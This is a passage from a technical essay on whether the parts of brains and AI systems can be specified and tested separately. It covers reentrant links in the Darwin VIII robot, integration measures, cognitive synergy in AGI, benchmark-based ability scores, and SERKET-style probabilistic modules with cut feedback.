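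The robot explored a walled enclosure with pairs of coloured shapes on two opposite walls. In one version of the task, the target was a red diamond, and a tone drew the robot towards it during training. The other shapes were a red square and a green diamond, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify the target. After 15 to 20 minutes of training, the researchers turned off the tone and measured how much of the time the robot kept the target centred in its view. They ran 12 sessions, with three differently wired nervous systems and four targets. The robots tracked their targets more than 80% of the time.

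The researchers then removed many of the excitatory reentrant links between areas, which left a feedforward visual system, and amplified the output of V2 and V4 to compensate for the lost activity. The robots tracked the target significantly less well, whether the links were missing only during the test or during training as well. The median correlation between the phases of different areas was 0.36 in the intact robots, 0.21 in those that lost the links only for the test, and 0.17 in those that had also trained without them.

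Seth and colleagues concluded that reentrant links were essential for performing above chance. That may be true of Darwin VIII, but its designers had chosen to distinguish objects by timing. Its learning rule strengthened connections between units that fired in phase, so removing the links that kept them in phase was bound to hurt performance. A feedforward network with a unit that responds only to red and diagonal lines together could presumably do the same task without any synchrony. The experiment shows that Edelman's mechanism can work in a real room, but not that brains use it.

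Some vision researchers doubt that there is a binding problem. Scholte and de Haan (2025) argue that the brain doesn't need to integrate separately processed features, partly because many visual neurons already respond to several features at once and partly because deep neural networks have no such step. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies that Scholte and de Haan have not explained key evidence for the problem, and that artificial networks don't face the same constraints as a brain.

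### What the loops change in Darwin VIII

Darwin VIII is useful for thinking about component tests because its designers published the rule for every connection. The excitatory links that run backwards between its visual areas affect a unit only if that unit is already active. Signals from IT can make a V4 unit for red fire more strongly or at a different moment, but they can't make it start firing when there is no red in its patch of the image. A tester could therefore check the unit's response to red in isolation, but would learn little about its timing.

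Learning is more of a problem for testing parts separately. The team also simulated a network of only three units, in which two units received steady input and sent signals to the third. Reentrant links ran between the first two and back to them from the third. All three units synchronised within ten cycles, but without the reentrant links they did not synchronise even over 10,000. When the team let the forward connections learn, they nearly doubled in strength over 1,000 cycles in the intact network but shrank to about a tenth of their original strength in the network without reentrant links.

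The forward connections had the same learning rule in both cases, but they changed in opposite directions because of links elsewhere in the network. An engineer who trained the forward part alone and added the reentrant links afterwards would start with a very different component from the one that develops in the complete network. The network has only three units, far fewer than a brain, but it clearly illustrates the concern that led Nakamura and colleagues to insist on optimising their separately written modules together.

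### Measuring integration

How much the parts of a system depend on each other is a matter of degree. In *A Measure for Brain Complexity* (1994), Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed a way to put a number on it. They defined the integration of a system X as the sum of its parts' entropies minus the entropy of the whole:

I(X) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X).

Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. A unit that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. Two such units that are independent have four equally likely joint states, so the entropy of the pair is 2 bits and the integration is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If the units always match, only two joint states are possible, so the entropy of the pair is 1 bit and the integration is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If they match nine times out of ten, the integration is about 0.53 bits.

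For the question of modules, it also matters where in the system the integration is. If we divide the system into two modules, A and B, then

I(X) = I(A) + I(B) + MI(A; B),

where the last term, the mutual information, is how much the state of one module tells us about the state of the other. Take four units in two pairs. The units in each pair always agree, while the two pairs agree with each other only 60% of the time. Each pair has 1 bit of integration, and the mutual information between the pairs is about 0.03 bits. The whole system has about 2.03 bits of integration, which is a lot for four units, but almost none of it crosses the boundary between the pairs. So a high figure for the brain as a whole would not show that it has no modules.

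Another limitation for testing is that the measure detects correlation, not influence. Two lamps on the same switch are always on or off together, so they have 1 bit of integration even though neither affects the other, and an engineer can test each one separately. To find out whether one part depends on another, someone has to change one of them and see what happens to the other.

More integration isn't necessarily better, either. Edelman and Gally discuss the anaesthetic propofol, which makes slow oscillations across the brain highly synchronous. Some researchers think people lose consciousness because brain areas can no longer do different things. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman had a similar concern in 1994 and defined a further measure, complexity, which is high when small groups of units behave fairly independently but the system as a whole is integrated. They thought brains combined specialised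 parts with integration, a much more moderate claim than that brains have no parts.

### Schierwagen's stronger conclusion

Schierwagen concludes that there is no natural way to decompose the brain, in structure or in function, and that attempts to reverse-engineer it "must necessarily fail".

Part of Schierwagen's argument is about superposition. A system obeys superposition if its response to several inputs together is the sum of its responses to each one alone. If y = 2a + 3b, raising a by 1 raises y by 2 whatever b is, so we can study the two inputs separately and add up the results. But if y = ab, the effect of a depends on b. Schierwagen thinks modular analysis needs something like superposition, so that the behaviour of the modules adds up to the behaviour of the whole, and he therefore rules it out for strongly nonlinear systems.

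This requirement is too strict. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the effect of each input depends on the other, as in y = ab. Computers contain billions of nonlinear gates, and engineers can still specify what each one does because a gate follows the same rule wherever it is in the circuit. Schierwagen also notes that people often use "linear" to mean that a system can be decomposed into independent modules. If calling brains nonlinear only means that they can't be decomposed that way, then it repeats the conclusion without supporting it.

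Nonlinear systems can also have weakly coupled parts. In Simon's building, heat flow was proportional to the temperature difference. If the heat travelled by radiation instead, the flow would depend on the fourth power of the temperature, which is strongly nonlinear. But as long as little heat passed between rooms, each room would still reach a uniform temperature long before the building did.

Even when the interaction is strong, knowing about the parts can be enough to predict the whole. Suppose that two oscillators run at f₁ = 38 and f₂ = 42 cycles per second when they are alone, and that each one pulls the other towards its own phase:

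dθ₁/dt = f₁ + k sin 2π(θ₂ − θ₁), dθ₂/dt = f₂ + k sin 2π(θ₁ − θ₂).

Here θ is the phase, measured in cycles, and k is the strength of the coupling. If k is at least 2, the oscillators lock together and both run at 40. Measuring only how fast each one runs alone would give the wrong answer for the whole system, but we could calculate the right answer if we also measured how each one responds to a push. Components in a strongly coupled system may need more thorough tests than usual, but that doesn't make them impossible to test. With thousands of different parts, the calculation could become infeasible, which is probably the best version of Schierwagen's worry.

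He also borrows an argument from the biologist Richard Levins, who distinguished between systems that someone assembled from parts and systems whose parts evolved together. Levins warned that parts which evolved together may be "not even obviously separable", and that there may be many ways to divide the system, none of them the proper one. This is a more serious problem than nonlinearity, but it doesn't apply to everything that evolved. The heart and the lungs evolved together and depend on each other, yet a transplanted heart still pumps even though surgeons have cut its nerves.

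The cortex has proved harder to divide into modules. Many neuroscientists hoped that it consisted of repeated columns, each performing the same basic computation. Schierwagen cites findings that the density and types of neurons vary between columns, that some species have no columns, and that nobody has identified the computation. These findings are strong evidence against treating columns as modules, but the cortex could be divided in other ways. His evidence about larger regions is a bigger problem for a project like Yamakawa's, because a structure often has several functions and a single function is often spread over several structures. A diagram that gives each circuit one function may therefore be wrong about many circuits.

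Finally, Schierwagen appeals to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that organisms contain loops of dependence that no computable model can capture, and that taking an organism apart destroys these loops. If Rosen was right, no computer program could fully simulate a brain, whether or not it had modules. Chu and Ho (2006) concluded that Rosen's central proof was wrong. Without Rosen's argument, Schierwagen's case depends on how strongly the parts of the brain interact, which he doesn't measure.

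### Whether beliefs reach perception

Researchers have argued at length about whether two-way wiring makes the visual system depend on the rest of the brain. Fibres run down to the visual areas from parts of the brain involved in thought and planning. If these fibres let beliefs change what people see, a specification of the visual system would have to account for those beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a mental system *encapsulated* if it can't draw on the rest of what a person knows.

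In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016), Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that vision may be encapsulated in this sense despite the descending fibres. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. That person knows the lines are equal, and fibres could carry this knowledge to the visual areas, but it doesn't correct what the person sees. Anatomy shows that a signal could travel along these fibres, but we need experiments on perception to find out what difference the signal makes.

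Many experiments seemed to show that beliefs and moods change perception, but Firestone and Scholl argued that the evidence was flawed. For example, people who had just recalled doing something unethical rated a room as darker. If the room really looked darker to them, grey patches should have looked darker too, and the effect should have vanished when they used grey patches to indicate the room's brightness. When Firestone and Scholl tried this, the effect remained, so it probably came from how people judged the room or answered the question rather than from how the room looked. They explained other results by attention, which they compared to moving one's eyes because it changes the input to the visual system without changing how the system works.

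Critics replied in commentaries published with the paper. Hackel and colleagues argued that the brain's wiring makes a modular mind implausible, and that the boundaries between perception, cognition and emotion disappear when we look at how the brain constructs experience. This reply seems to assume that connected areas must share information, which the illusion calls into question. Gary Lupyan's objection was better. He complained that Firestone and Scholl dismissed effects as "just" attention or "just" memory, when knowledge might change perception through them. Andy Clark made the related point that attention is not much like turning one's head, because it can alter processing throughout the visual system.

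This disagreement affects how a visual module can be tested. If attention only selects a place or a feature, it can be one of the module's inputs, and a stub for the rest of the mind might need only a few settings, such as "look left" or "favour red". If attention brings in everything a person knows about what they are looking at, a realistic stub would need that knowledge too. The Müller-Lyer illusion shows that at least some knowledge doesn't reach the module, but it is one kind of case and doesn't show how much does in others.

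Encapsulating the visual system from belief also wouldn't make the areas inside it independent of each other. Bullier's *Integrated model of visual processing* proposes that the parietal cortex makes a fast first analysis of a scene and sends the results back to V1 and V2, which then act as "active black-boards" for the other visual areas. On this model, V1's activity a moment after an image arrives depends partly on the parietal cortex's analysis. An engineer who copied the design might be able to test vision as a whole without simulating beliefs, but still be unable to test V1 without the parietal cortex.

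## The case from AGI engineering: components that work only together

Some AI engineers also concluded that the parts of an intelligent system depend too heavily on each other to be judged one at a time. One is Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the 2007 book that helped give artificial general intelligence (AGI) its name. He led OpenCog, a project to combine several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning, in a single program.

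In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) tried to explain why researchers couldn't agree on how to tell whether a project was partway to AGI. Researchers had proposed many tests, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, answering questions about a story, passing the elementary-school reading curriculum, or learning to play any video game from experience. For each test, some researchers thought that only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others expected someone to build a program that could pass the test and do nothing else. Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that the difficulty came from the nature of general intelligence itself, and that a better test therefore wouldn't help.

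### Cognitive synergy

They started from the hypothesis of *cognitive synergy*, that human-level AGI depends on several components helping one another. As an illustration, they imagined an AGI with ten critical components. It reaches human level with all ten, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They didn't believe in a definite list of ten, and they expected many routes to AGI with different components, but they thought real systems would behave roughly like this.

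Suppose, for illustration, that a system of ten components scores 100, any nine of them score 50, any eight score 20 and any six score 2. Adding two components raises the score by 18 points if the system has six, but by 80 points if it has eight. If an engineer removes one component at a time from the full system to measure what each contributes, each seems to contribute 50 points, which adds up to 500 points in a system that scores 100.

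Goertzel and Wigmore then added a stronger premise, which they called tricky cognitive synergy. It holds that for any task, someone can build one system that is much simpler than every combination of six of the ten components and does the task much better. They found this plausible because a component that has to work with many others needs more internal flexibility than one that works alone. In OpenCog, preparing an AI process for tight integration took more work than preparing a similar one for use by itself.

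If they were right, narrow programs would beat an unfinished AGI on every test, and a project on the right track might have little to show until it was almost complete. They compared an unfinished AGI to two-thirds of a brain. They admitted that they hadn't proved anything, and said they would celebrate if someone found a good way to measure partial progress.

In the discussion that followed, Russell Wallace suggested using many tests at once. A chess program might beat the unfinished AGI at chess, but it would score nothing at reading, so no narrow program could win a broad enough set of tests. Goertzel objected to a similar proposal because the ranking would depend on how much weight each test carried. That is true, but a broad set of tests still seems to address the premise about narrow programs. It doesn't address synergy, because a system that can hardly do anything would score close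 to zero on the whole set.

The ten-component illustration is also a weaker argument against separate testing than it looks. A torch gives no light if its battery, bulb or switch is missing, but anyone can still test the battery with a voltmeter. With this kind of synergy, we can't judge a part by how well an incomplete system performs, but we can still test the part against a specification, if we can write one.

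Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, argued in a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's post that the difficulty extends inside the components. Designers who want slightly better behaviour from a mechanism would like to get it with a small change. Loosemore expected that the mechanism they needed would often be very different from the one they had, so programmers would keep tuning a system that nearly worked, make no progress, and not know why. His solution was to stay as close as possible to the design of the human mind, because evolution had presumably found a region where small changes in mechanism produce small changes in behaviour. This is an argument for something like Yamakawa's plan, although Loosemore wanted to start from cognitive psychology instead of the brain's wiring.

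The success of neural networks is some evidence against his view. Training adjusts an enormous number of parameters by tiny amounts, and the network gradually improves, which would be hard to explain if such traps were everywhere. His worry may still apply to mechanisms that people design by hand, because designers have no comparable procedure for finding the next small improvement.

### Theories that need not combine

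In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I*, Kristinn Thórisson (2009) criticised researchers for splitting intelligence, mostly by possible application, into problems that a student or a small team could solve in a few years. He pointed out that this leads to a complete understanding only if someone later puts the results together. Theories that each explain their own part well may not combine, because they may differ in scope or make incompatible assumptions. For example, a theory of vision might end with a list of the objects in a scene, while a theory of language starts from who is doing what to whom.

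Thórisson had spent a decade building large systems out of modules. One let Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children. Another was an artificial radio host that learned, while talking to people, to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. He described these systems as highly modular, since most modules were small, but also as monolithic, since removing any one module broke them. Although the components worked only together, people had made them separately, as with the torch, and some came from outside companies that didn't let his team see how they worked.

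His main complaint was that such systems can't grow. Attention and learning have to reach every part of a mind, but his modules exchanged data in fixed formats and could use only the connections a programmer had foreseen. He concluded that engineers should stop designing architectures by hand and develop systems that generate their own code and organise themselves.

Language models partly support Thórisson's argument. Researchers used to build separate systems for translating, summarising and answering questions, but one training process now produces a model that does all three, without anyone having to reconcile the separate theories. However, people still design the transformer, and the arrangement of its layers usually doesn't change while it learns, so it is not the self-organising architecture he wanted.

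### Systems that change their own inputs

While Goertzel and Thórisson were concerned with connections inside a system, Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, look at a connection that runs through the outside world. Systems engineers usually divide a system into components, specify how each should turn inputs into outputs, and expect the components to behave as specified once assembled. This requires a clean separation between inputs and outputs. An AI system that acts on its environment changes what it will receive next, so its inputs are not independent of its outputs.

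A program that steers a car might make only tiny errors when its engineers test it on video from a careful human driver who always stayed in the middle of the lane. On the road, those errors move the car a little to the left, and after a few seconds the camera shows the lane from an angle that never appeared in the video. The program passed every test, but its own steering led to a situation the tests didn't include. Recorded stubs have the same problem, except that they stand in for a neighbouring module, while the video stands in for the world.

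Cody and colleagues conclude that general intelligence needs different engineering principles, but the example doesn't fully support that. Thermostats and autopilots also change their own inputs, and engineers have long specified their parts and tested them against a model of the surroundings. This works if the surroundings are simple enough to model. A general AI system would have to deal with people, who react to what it does and are much harder to model realistically.

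Cody and colleagues also use a result from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, the Law of Requisite Variety. If V measures variety in bits, the smallest variety of outcomes Z that a system can achieve is

min V(Z) = max{V(X) − V(Y), 0},

where X stands for the disturbances from outside and Y for the system's responses. Suppose there are eight equally likely disturbances (3 bits) and four possible responses (2 bits), and that no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Then at least 1 bit of variety remains, and the system can't narrow the outcomes to fewer than two. A system with a fixed set of responses will eventually fall short if its surroundings keep producing new kinds of disturbance.

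They therefore divide a system into a *core*, the elements of its inputs and outputs that stay the same between two times, and a *periphery*, the elements that change. The usual decomposition methods still work for the core. In a neural network, the core includes the rules for passing signals between layers and for correcting errors, while the periphery includes the weights and training data.

This leaves engineers with the least informative part of the network, because two networks that follow the same rules can do completely different things if their weights differ. Cody and colleagues also acknowledge that the components of the core, though stable, may depend on one another. An engineer can use the distinction to identify which specifications are likely to remain valid, but not which parts will behave the same in isolation.

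Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, looked for a core and a periphery in an image network, ResNet-50. They trained it on pictures from ten classes, retrained it on a hundred, and tracked the entropy of the weights in its fully connected layers. At least three layers hardly changed, and the middle layers changed most. They took this as evidence of a core and a periphery, but some layers will change less than others in almost any retrained network. They didn't test whether the stable layers could do anything useful without the rest.

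### What happened to the prediction

Goertzel and Wigmore's argument implies that progress towards AGI should be nearly invisible until late, but general-purpose language models have improved measurably year after year. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared major models from 2019 to 2025 and found that scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 34 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one index, in which doing well on harder benchmarks counts for more. According to Globaia, the best model's score on this index rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

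General models also overtook narrow ones. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it did better on most standard language benchmarks than systems that researchers had tuned for a particular benchmark. Narrow programs still have an advantage on some tasks, as when a calculator multiplies with less computation than any language model, but the prediction was about every test.

AI systems have done better on some of the tests on the 2011 list than on others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing. The closest thing to the video-game test is probably ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into new environments without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%, according to *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026). Later that year GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a new adapter between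 the model and the test, according to results quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Making coffee in a strange house is harder to do with a language model alone, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that robots still struggle in unstructured environments.

The ARC-AGI-3 score stayed near zero and then rose quickly, which looks a little like what Goertzel and Wigmore expected. But models that failed this test were already useful for many other things. It is hard to defend the 2011 argument by saying that language models are only narrow systems that happen to pass tests, because Goertzel and Wigmore were worried about programs designed to pass one particular test.

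A better defence is that the prediction was about a different way of building AGI. Suppose a system's performance is the product of its ten components' qualities, each between 0 and 1. This is extreme synergy, because one missing component reduces performance to zero. An engineer who adds perfect components one at a time will see no performance until the tenth is in place. But if all ten are present from the start and improve together, performance rises from 0.11 when each has quality 0.8 to 0.35 at 0.9 and 0.60 at 0.95. Training a whole network at once is more like the second approach. Synergy may therefore be common inside trained models even though the prediction about tests failed. Yamakawa's stub-driven development also starts with every component in place, so it might avoid the long wait for results.

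### Scoring intelligence one ability at a time

In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel, Goertzel and colleagues thought it "practically impossible" to develop a comprehensive, fine-grained measurement system for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues have since proposed one. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. They test ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, each worth ten points. Psychologists developed that theory by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people.

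| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored above zero on six of the ten abilities. If the abilities were like Goertzel and Wigmore's ten components, GPT-4 should have been nearly useless, but people used it for many kinds of work. An ability is not a component, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it suggests that a system can be useful with several abilities missing.

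Adding up the scores assumes that a point in one ability is worth the same however the system does in the others. It doesn't require the abilities to be statistically independent. A school can add marks in physics and mathematics even though the same pupils tend to do well in both. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the total can mislead, because a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also describe the abilities as deeply interdependent. For example, following a film takes sight, hearing and working memory.

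Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

AGIₚ = ((1/n) Σᵢ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where sᵢ is the score for ability i. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, weak abilities pull the result down further. Averaging over values of p from −1 to 1 reduces GPT-5 from 58% (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

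This fits the idea of interdependent abilities better than a plain sum does, but the figures are fragile. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny positive number. The result depends on that number as well as on the scores. With the scores in the table, a floor of one-millionth of full marks gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15%, and a floor of one-thousandth gives 31%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark, but GPT-5 did much better on some other benchmarks.

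The choice of abilities matters as much as the formula. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from a framework with 16 broad abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), by contrast, bases half of the generality score on sensing and movement, so a system that reasoned perfectly but scored zero on them would get 50%.

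In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list eight basic faculties, such as memory and attention, and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, which require the basic faculties to work together. Instead of a total score, they would report, for each faculty, the percentage of a representative sample of educated adults that the system outperforms. They expect a serious weakness in any faculty to prevent a system from doing some tasks that most people can do, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to show this.

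### Why the scores rise together

Many leaderboards treat each benchmark as a measure of a separate ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) expresses this as a testable model in which the abilities behind any two benchmarks, fₖ and fₗ, have zero covariance:

Cov(fₖ, fₗ) = 0.

For language models this is clearly wrong. Krakauer examined the scores of 19 models on the same five benchmarks and found that one factor, a weighted mix of the scores, accounted for 90% of the variation. The equivalent figure for people is usually 40–60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

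In the 2011 discussion, Goertzel said that people who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, whereas the AI programs that solved analogies could do nothing else useful. But language models that score well on one test now tend to score well on others.

Part of this comes from comparing models from different years. Newer models are better at almost everything, which makes any two benchmarks look related, as Epoch AI notes. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the single factor still explained 77% of the variation. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. He thinks models have begun to specialise as they hand reasoning over to tools, but the later group contained only four models, far too few to establish a change.

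Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews one study that found a single factor and another that found several, including comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to researchers testing different models and using benchmarks that cover too little of what models can do.

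Even a very strong general factor wouldn't show that a model has one general mechanism. Training a model with more computing power and more text may improve many separate mechanisms at once. Krakauer mentions another possibility, which psychologists have proposed for people, that each test draws on many small processes and different tests share some of them. Correlated scores are compatible with separable modules, synergy between modules, or no modules at all.

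### Testing an ability and testing a part

A car's stopping distance depends on its brakes, tyres, weight and driver, so measuring it tests an ability of the whole car. Measuring a brake pad's friction in a machine tests only a part. Benchmarks are like the stopping-distance test. A mathematics benchmark runs the entire model, so a good score doesn't show that the model has a mathematics module, or that such a module would work without the rest. Finding out whether trained networks contain such parts requires experiments on their internals. The success of scoring abilities one by one is therefore evidence against Goertzel and Wigmore's prediction, but it doesn't support the claim that the parts can be tested separately.

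Burnell and colleagues say their taxonomy describes what a system can do, not how it does it. They also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because its components "may not even be easily separable" and a model alone may perform differently from the product that people use. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from the same model with different adapters. But testing the whole system makes it harder to tell which ability a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar substitutions, such as using a very long working memory to compensate for being unable to store anything new.

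Engineers can also measure what a part contributes by running the same system with and without it. *Gubernaut* (2026), which describes an add-on controller for language-model agents, distinguishes this from measuring how capable the agent is. The comparison helps someone decide whether to install the controller in that agent, but under synergy the result may not hold for a different agent. In the ten-component example, improving one component from 0.8 to 0.9 adds almost 4 percentage points to performance if the other nine have quality 0.9, but only about 0.02 percentage points if they have quality 0.5.

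## Probabilistic modules: when learning from the rest of the system helps and when it harms

Nakamura and colleagues built SERKET on the view that engineers can write modules separately as long as the modules learn together. But statisticians who assemble large models from smaller ones have often found that a module learns better when the others can't influence it. Whether the influence helps depends mostly on how wrong the other modules are and how much the module can learn from its own data.

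### Sharing a latent variable

Suppose module 1 receives an observation o, such as the look and feel of an object, and has to infer the object's category, z₁. Module 2 sits one level up. It has a latent variable of its own, z₂, and models how z₁ depends on it. SERKET settles the shared variable z₁ by drawing it from

P(z₁ | o, z₂) ∝ P(z₁ | o) P(z₁ | z₂),

where ∝ means that the program rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Module 1 can calculate the first factor without any information about how module 2 works, and module 2 can calculate the second without ever receiving o. If z₁ has a limited number of possible values, the exchange has five steps:

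1. Module 1 calculates P(z₁ | o), the probability of each category given its own observation.
2. It sends these probabilities to module 2.
3. Module 2 treats them as data and learns from them how z₁ depends on z₂.
4. It sends P(z₁ | z₂) back.
5. Module 1 multiplies the two sets of probabilities, draws a category, and updates its own parameters to fit.

The modules repeat this until their parameters settle. With ten categories, each message is ten numbers, however complicated the module that sends it. A programmer can therefore replace either module with a completely different model that sends and accepts messages in the same format.

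Some variables, such as a spoken sentence, have too many possible values for a module to send a probability for each. Instead, module 1 sends a handful of samples, and module 2 picks one with probability proportional to how well it fits. For example, a speech module might send ten guesses at a word, six of them "battle" and four "bottle". If the robot is holding a bottle, and module 2 makes "bottle" nine times as probable as "battle", module 2 picks "bottle" with probability (4 × 9) / (4 × 9 + 6 × 1), or about 86%. Module 2 can only pick from the ten guesses, so it can't pick "bottle" if the speech module never guesses it.

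### What changed when the modules learned together

In the first experiment, a robot recorded the look, sound and feel of various objects, and the joint angles of a person using them. One module sorted the objects into categories and another sorted the motions, both without labels. A third module learned which objects go with which motions. When the two sorting modules learned separately, they put 98% of the motions and 72% of the objects in the right category. When all three modules learned together, the figures rose to 100% and 94%. Nakamura and colleagues had also built a single, undivided model, which matched these results but required them to derive and program all the equations together. Dividing the model into modules made it much easier to change, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

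A test of the object module alone would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in the system. When it was connected to the other modules, its accuracy rose by 22 points and it made different mistakes. Alone, it confused shampoos with a similar-looking kind of object, but in the connected system it confused them with dressings, because people pour both. Some of the change in mistakes may be chance, since the joint model was as accurate as the connected modules but got different objects wrong.

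The experiment doesn't show that influence has to run in both directions. The motion module was nearly perfect by itself, so the object module might have improved just as much if it had received the motion categories and sent nothing back.

A second experiment does make that comparison. A person described objects to the robot, which started with no vocabulary and assigned every speech sound the same probability. In the one-way version, the speech module transcribed each utterance, divided it into words and passed them to the object module. In the SERKET version, the object module chose among several transcriptions, and the speech module learned words from the chosen transcriptions.

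| Measure | One-way | SERKET | Single joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition accuracy | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Word boundaries, precision | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Word boundaries, recall | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Object classification accuracy | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Here the return signal raised the object module's own accuracy by 14 points, because helping the speech module gave the object module better words to learn from. But recall, the share of real word boundaries that the robot found, fell because the robot attached short words to their neighbours, as in "bottleof".

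### Neural modules and the whole brain

SERKET could connect modules only in a hierarchy, and its learning methods did not suit neural networks. Taniguchi, Nakamura and colleagues (2019), in *Neuro-SERKET*, removed both limits. They tested the new version on 3,000 pairs, each an image of a handwritten digit and a recording of the same digit spoken in Japanese. One module compressed the images and a second clustered the results, while a third transcribed the recordings and a fourth clustered the words. The table shows how often each clustering module put an example in the right group as the researchers added connections.

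| Connections | Image clusters | Word clusters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 27.4% |
| Within the speech side | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Within each side | 63.7% | 91.8% |
| Within and between the sides | 91.0% | 93.7% |

The image clusters improved by 27 points when they were linked to the words, presumably because the speech was new evidence about the digit. The gain within the speech side was even larger, but new evidence can't explain it because both modules worked from the same recording. Taniguchi and colleagues think the transcriber learned to produce words that were easy to cluster. Those words weren't always correct. It typically transcribed seven as "na n na a", when the Japanese word is "na na". This is a mild case of a signal drifting towards what is useful to the module that receives it.

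The multiplication rule can also overcount how common each category is, because each module's probabilities may already reflect it. Say 90% of the objects in a house are cups, and neither module has any evidence about the object in front of the robot. Each module gives "cup" a probability of 0.9, and the product, after rescaling, is about 0.99. The exact formula divides by the prior probability once, which brings the answer back to 0.9. Neuro-SERKET avoids this correction by treating all categories as equally common beforehand. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that the framework relies heavily on this kind of approximation and that its limits still need investigation.

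*A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* describes a branch of the Whole Brain Architecture project that would connect its modules through SERKET, which lets each module keep its own learning method. End-to-end training of a neural network, by contrast, requires every part to be differentiable, so that the program can calculate how a small change to any parameter affects the result.

By 2021 researchers had a prototype on a real robot that learned language and behaviour at the same time. It had modules for vision, speech, language, learning from reward and longer-term planning. But the paper acknowledges that such systems involve only "very limited brain functions". Outside the hippocampus, designers were still drawing wiring maps for the cerebellum and several other regions, and hadn't yet designed the amygdala or the midbrain. Neuro-SERKET also couldn't yet include modules that learn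 the way large language models do. The good results came from systems with a few modules, each of which had something useful to contribute.

### Cutting feedback

A neighbouring module can also assign high probability to the wrong answer. Suppose a camera module gives "cup" 0.6 and "bowl" 0.4, and its neighbour mistakenly gives them 0.01 and 0.99. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and normalising gives "cup" a probability of about 0.015. The rule doesn't include a weight for how much to trust the neighbour.

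Statisticians run into this problem when they combine models from different fields. In drug research, one module describes how a drug moves through the body and another describes what the drug does there. Researchers usually understand the movement better, so they don't want errors in the effects module to change what they infer about the movement. The effects module may be *misspecified*, meaning that its assumptions don't fit the process that produced the data.

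Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, set out the general case. Module 1 has data Y₁ and an unknown quantity θ₁. Module 2 has data Y₂ and an unknown of its own, θ₂, but it also needs θ₁. When the whole model learns from all the data, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ₁ | Y₁, Y₂) ∝ p(θ₁ | Y₁) × p(Y₂ | θ₁).

The left side is the *full posterior*, the probabilities for θ₁ after both data sets. The first factor on the right is module 1's own posterior, which uses only its own data. The last factor is the feedback. It measures how probable module 2's data would be for each value of θ₁, averaged over the possible values of θ₂:

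p(Y₂ | θ₁) = ∫ p(Y₂ | θ₁, θ₂) p(θ₂ | θ₁) dθ₂.

*Cutting feedback* means leaving that factor out. Module 1 keeps its own posterior, and module 2 still makes use of it:

p_cut(θ₁, θ₂ | Y₁, Y₂) = p(θ₁ | Y₁) p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂).

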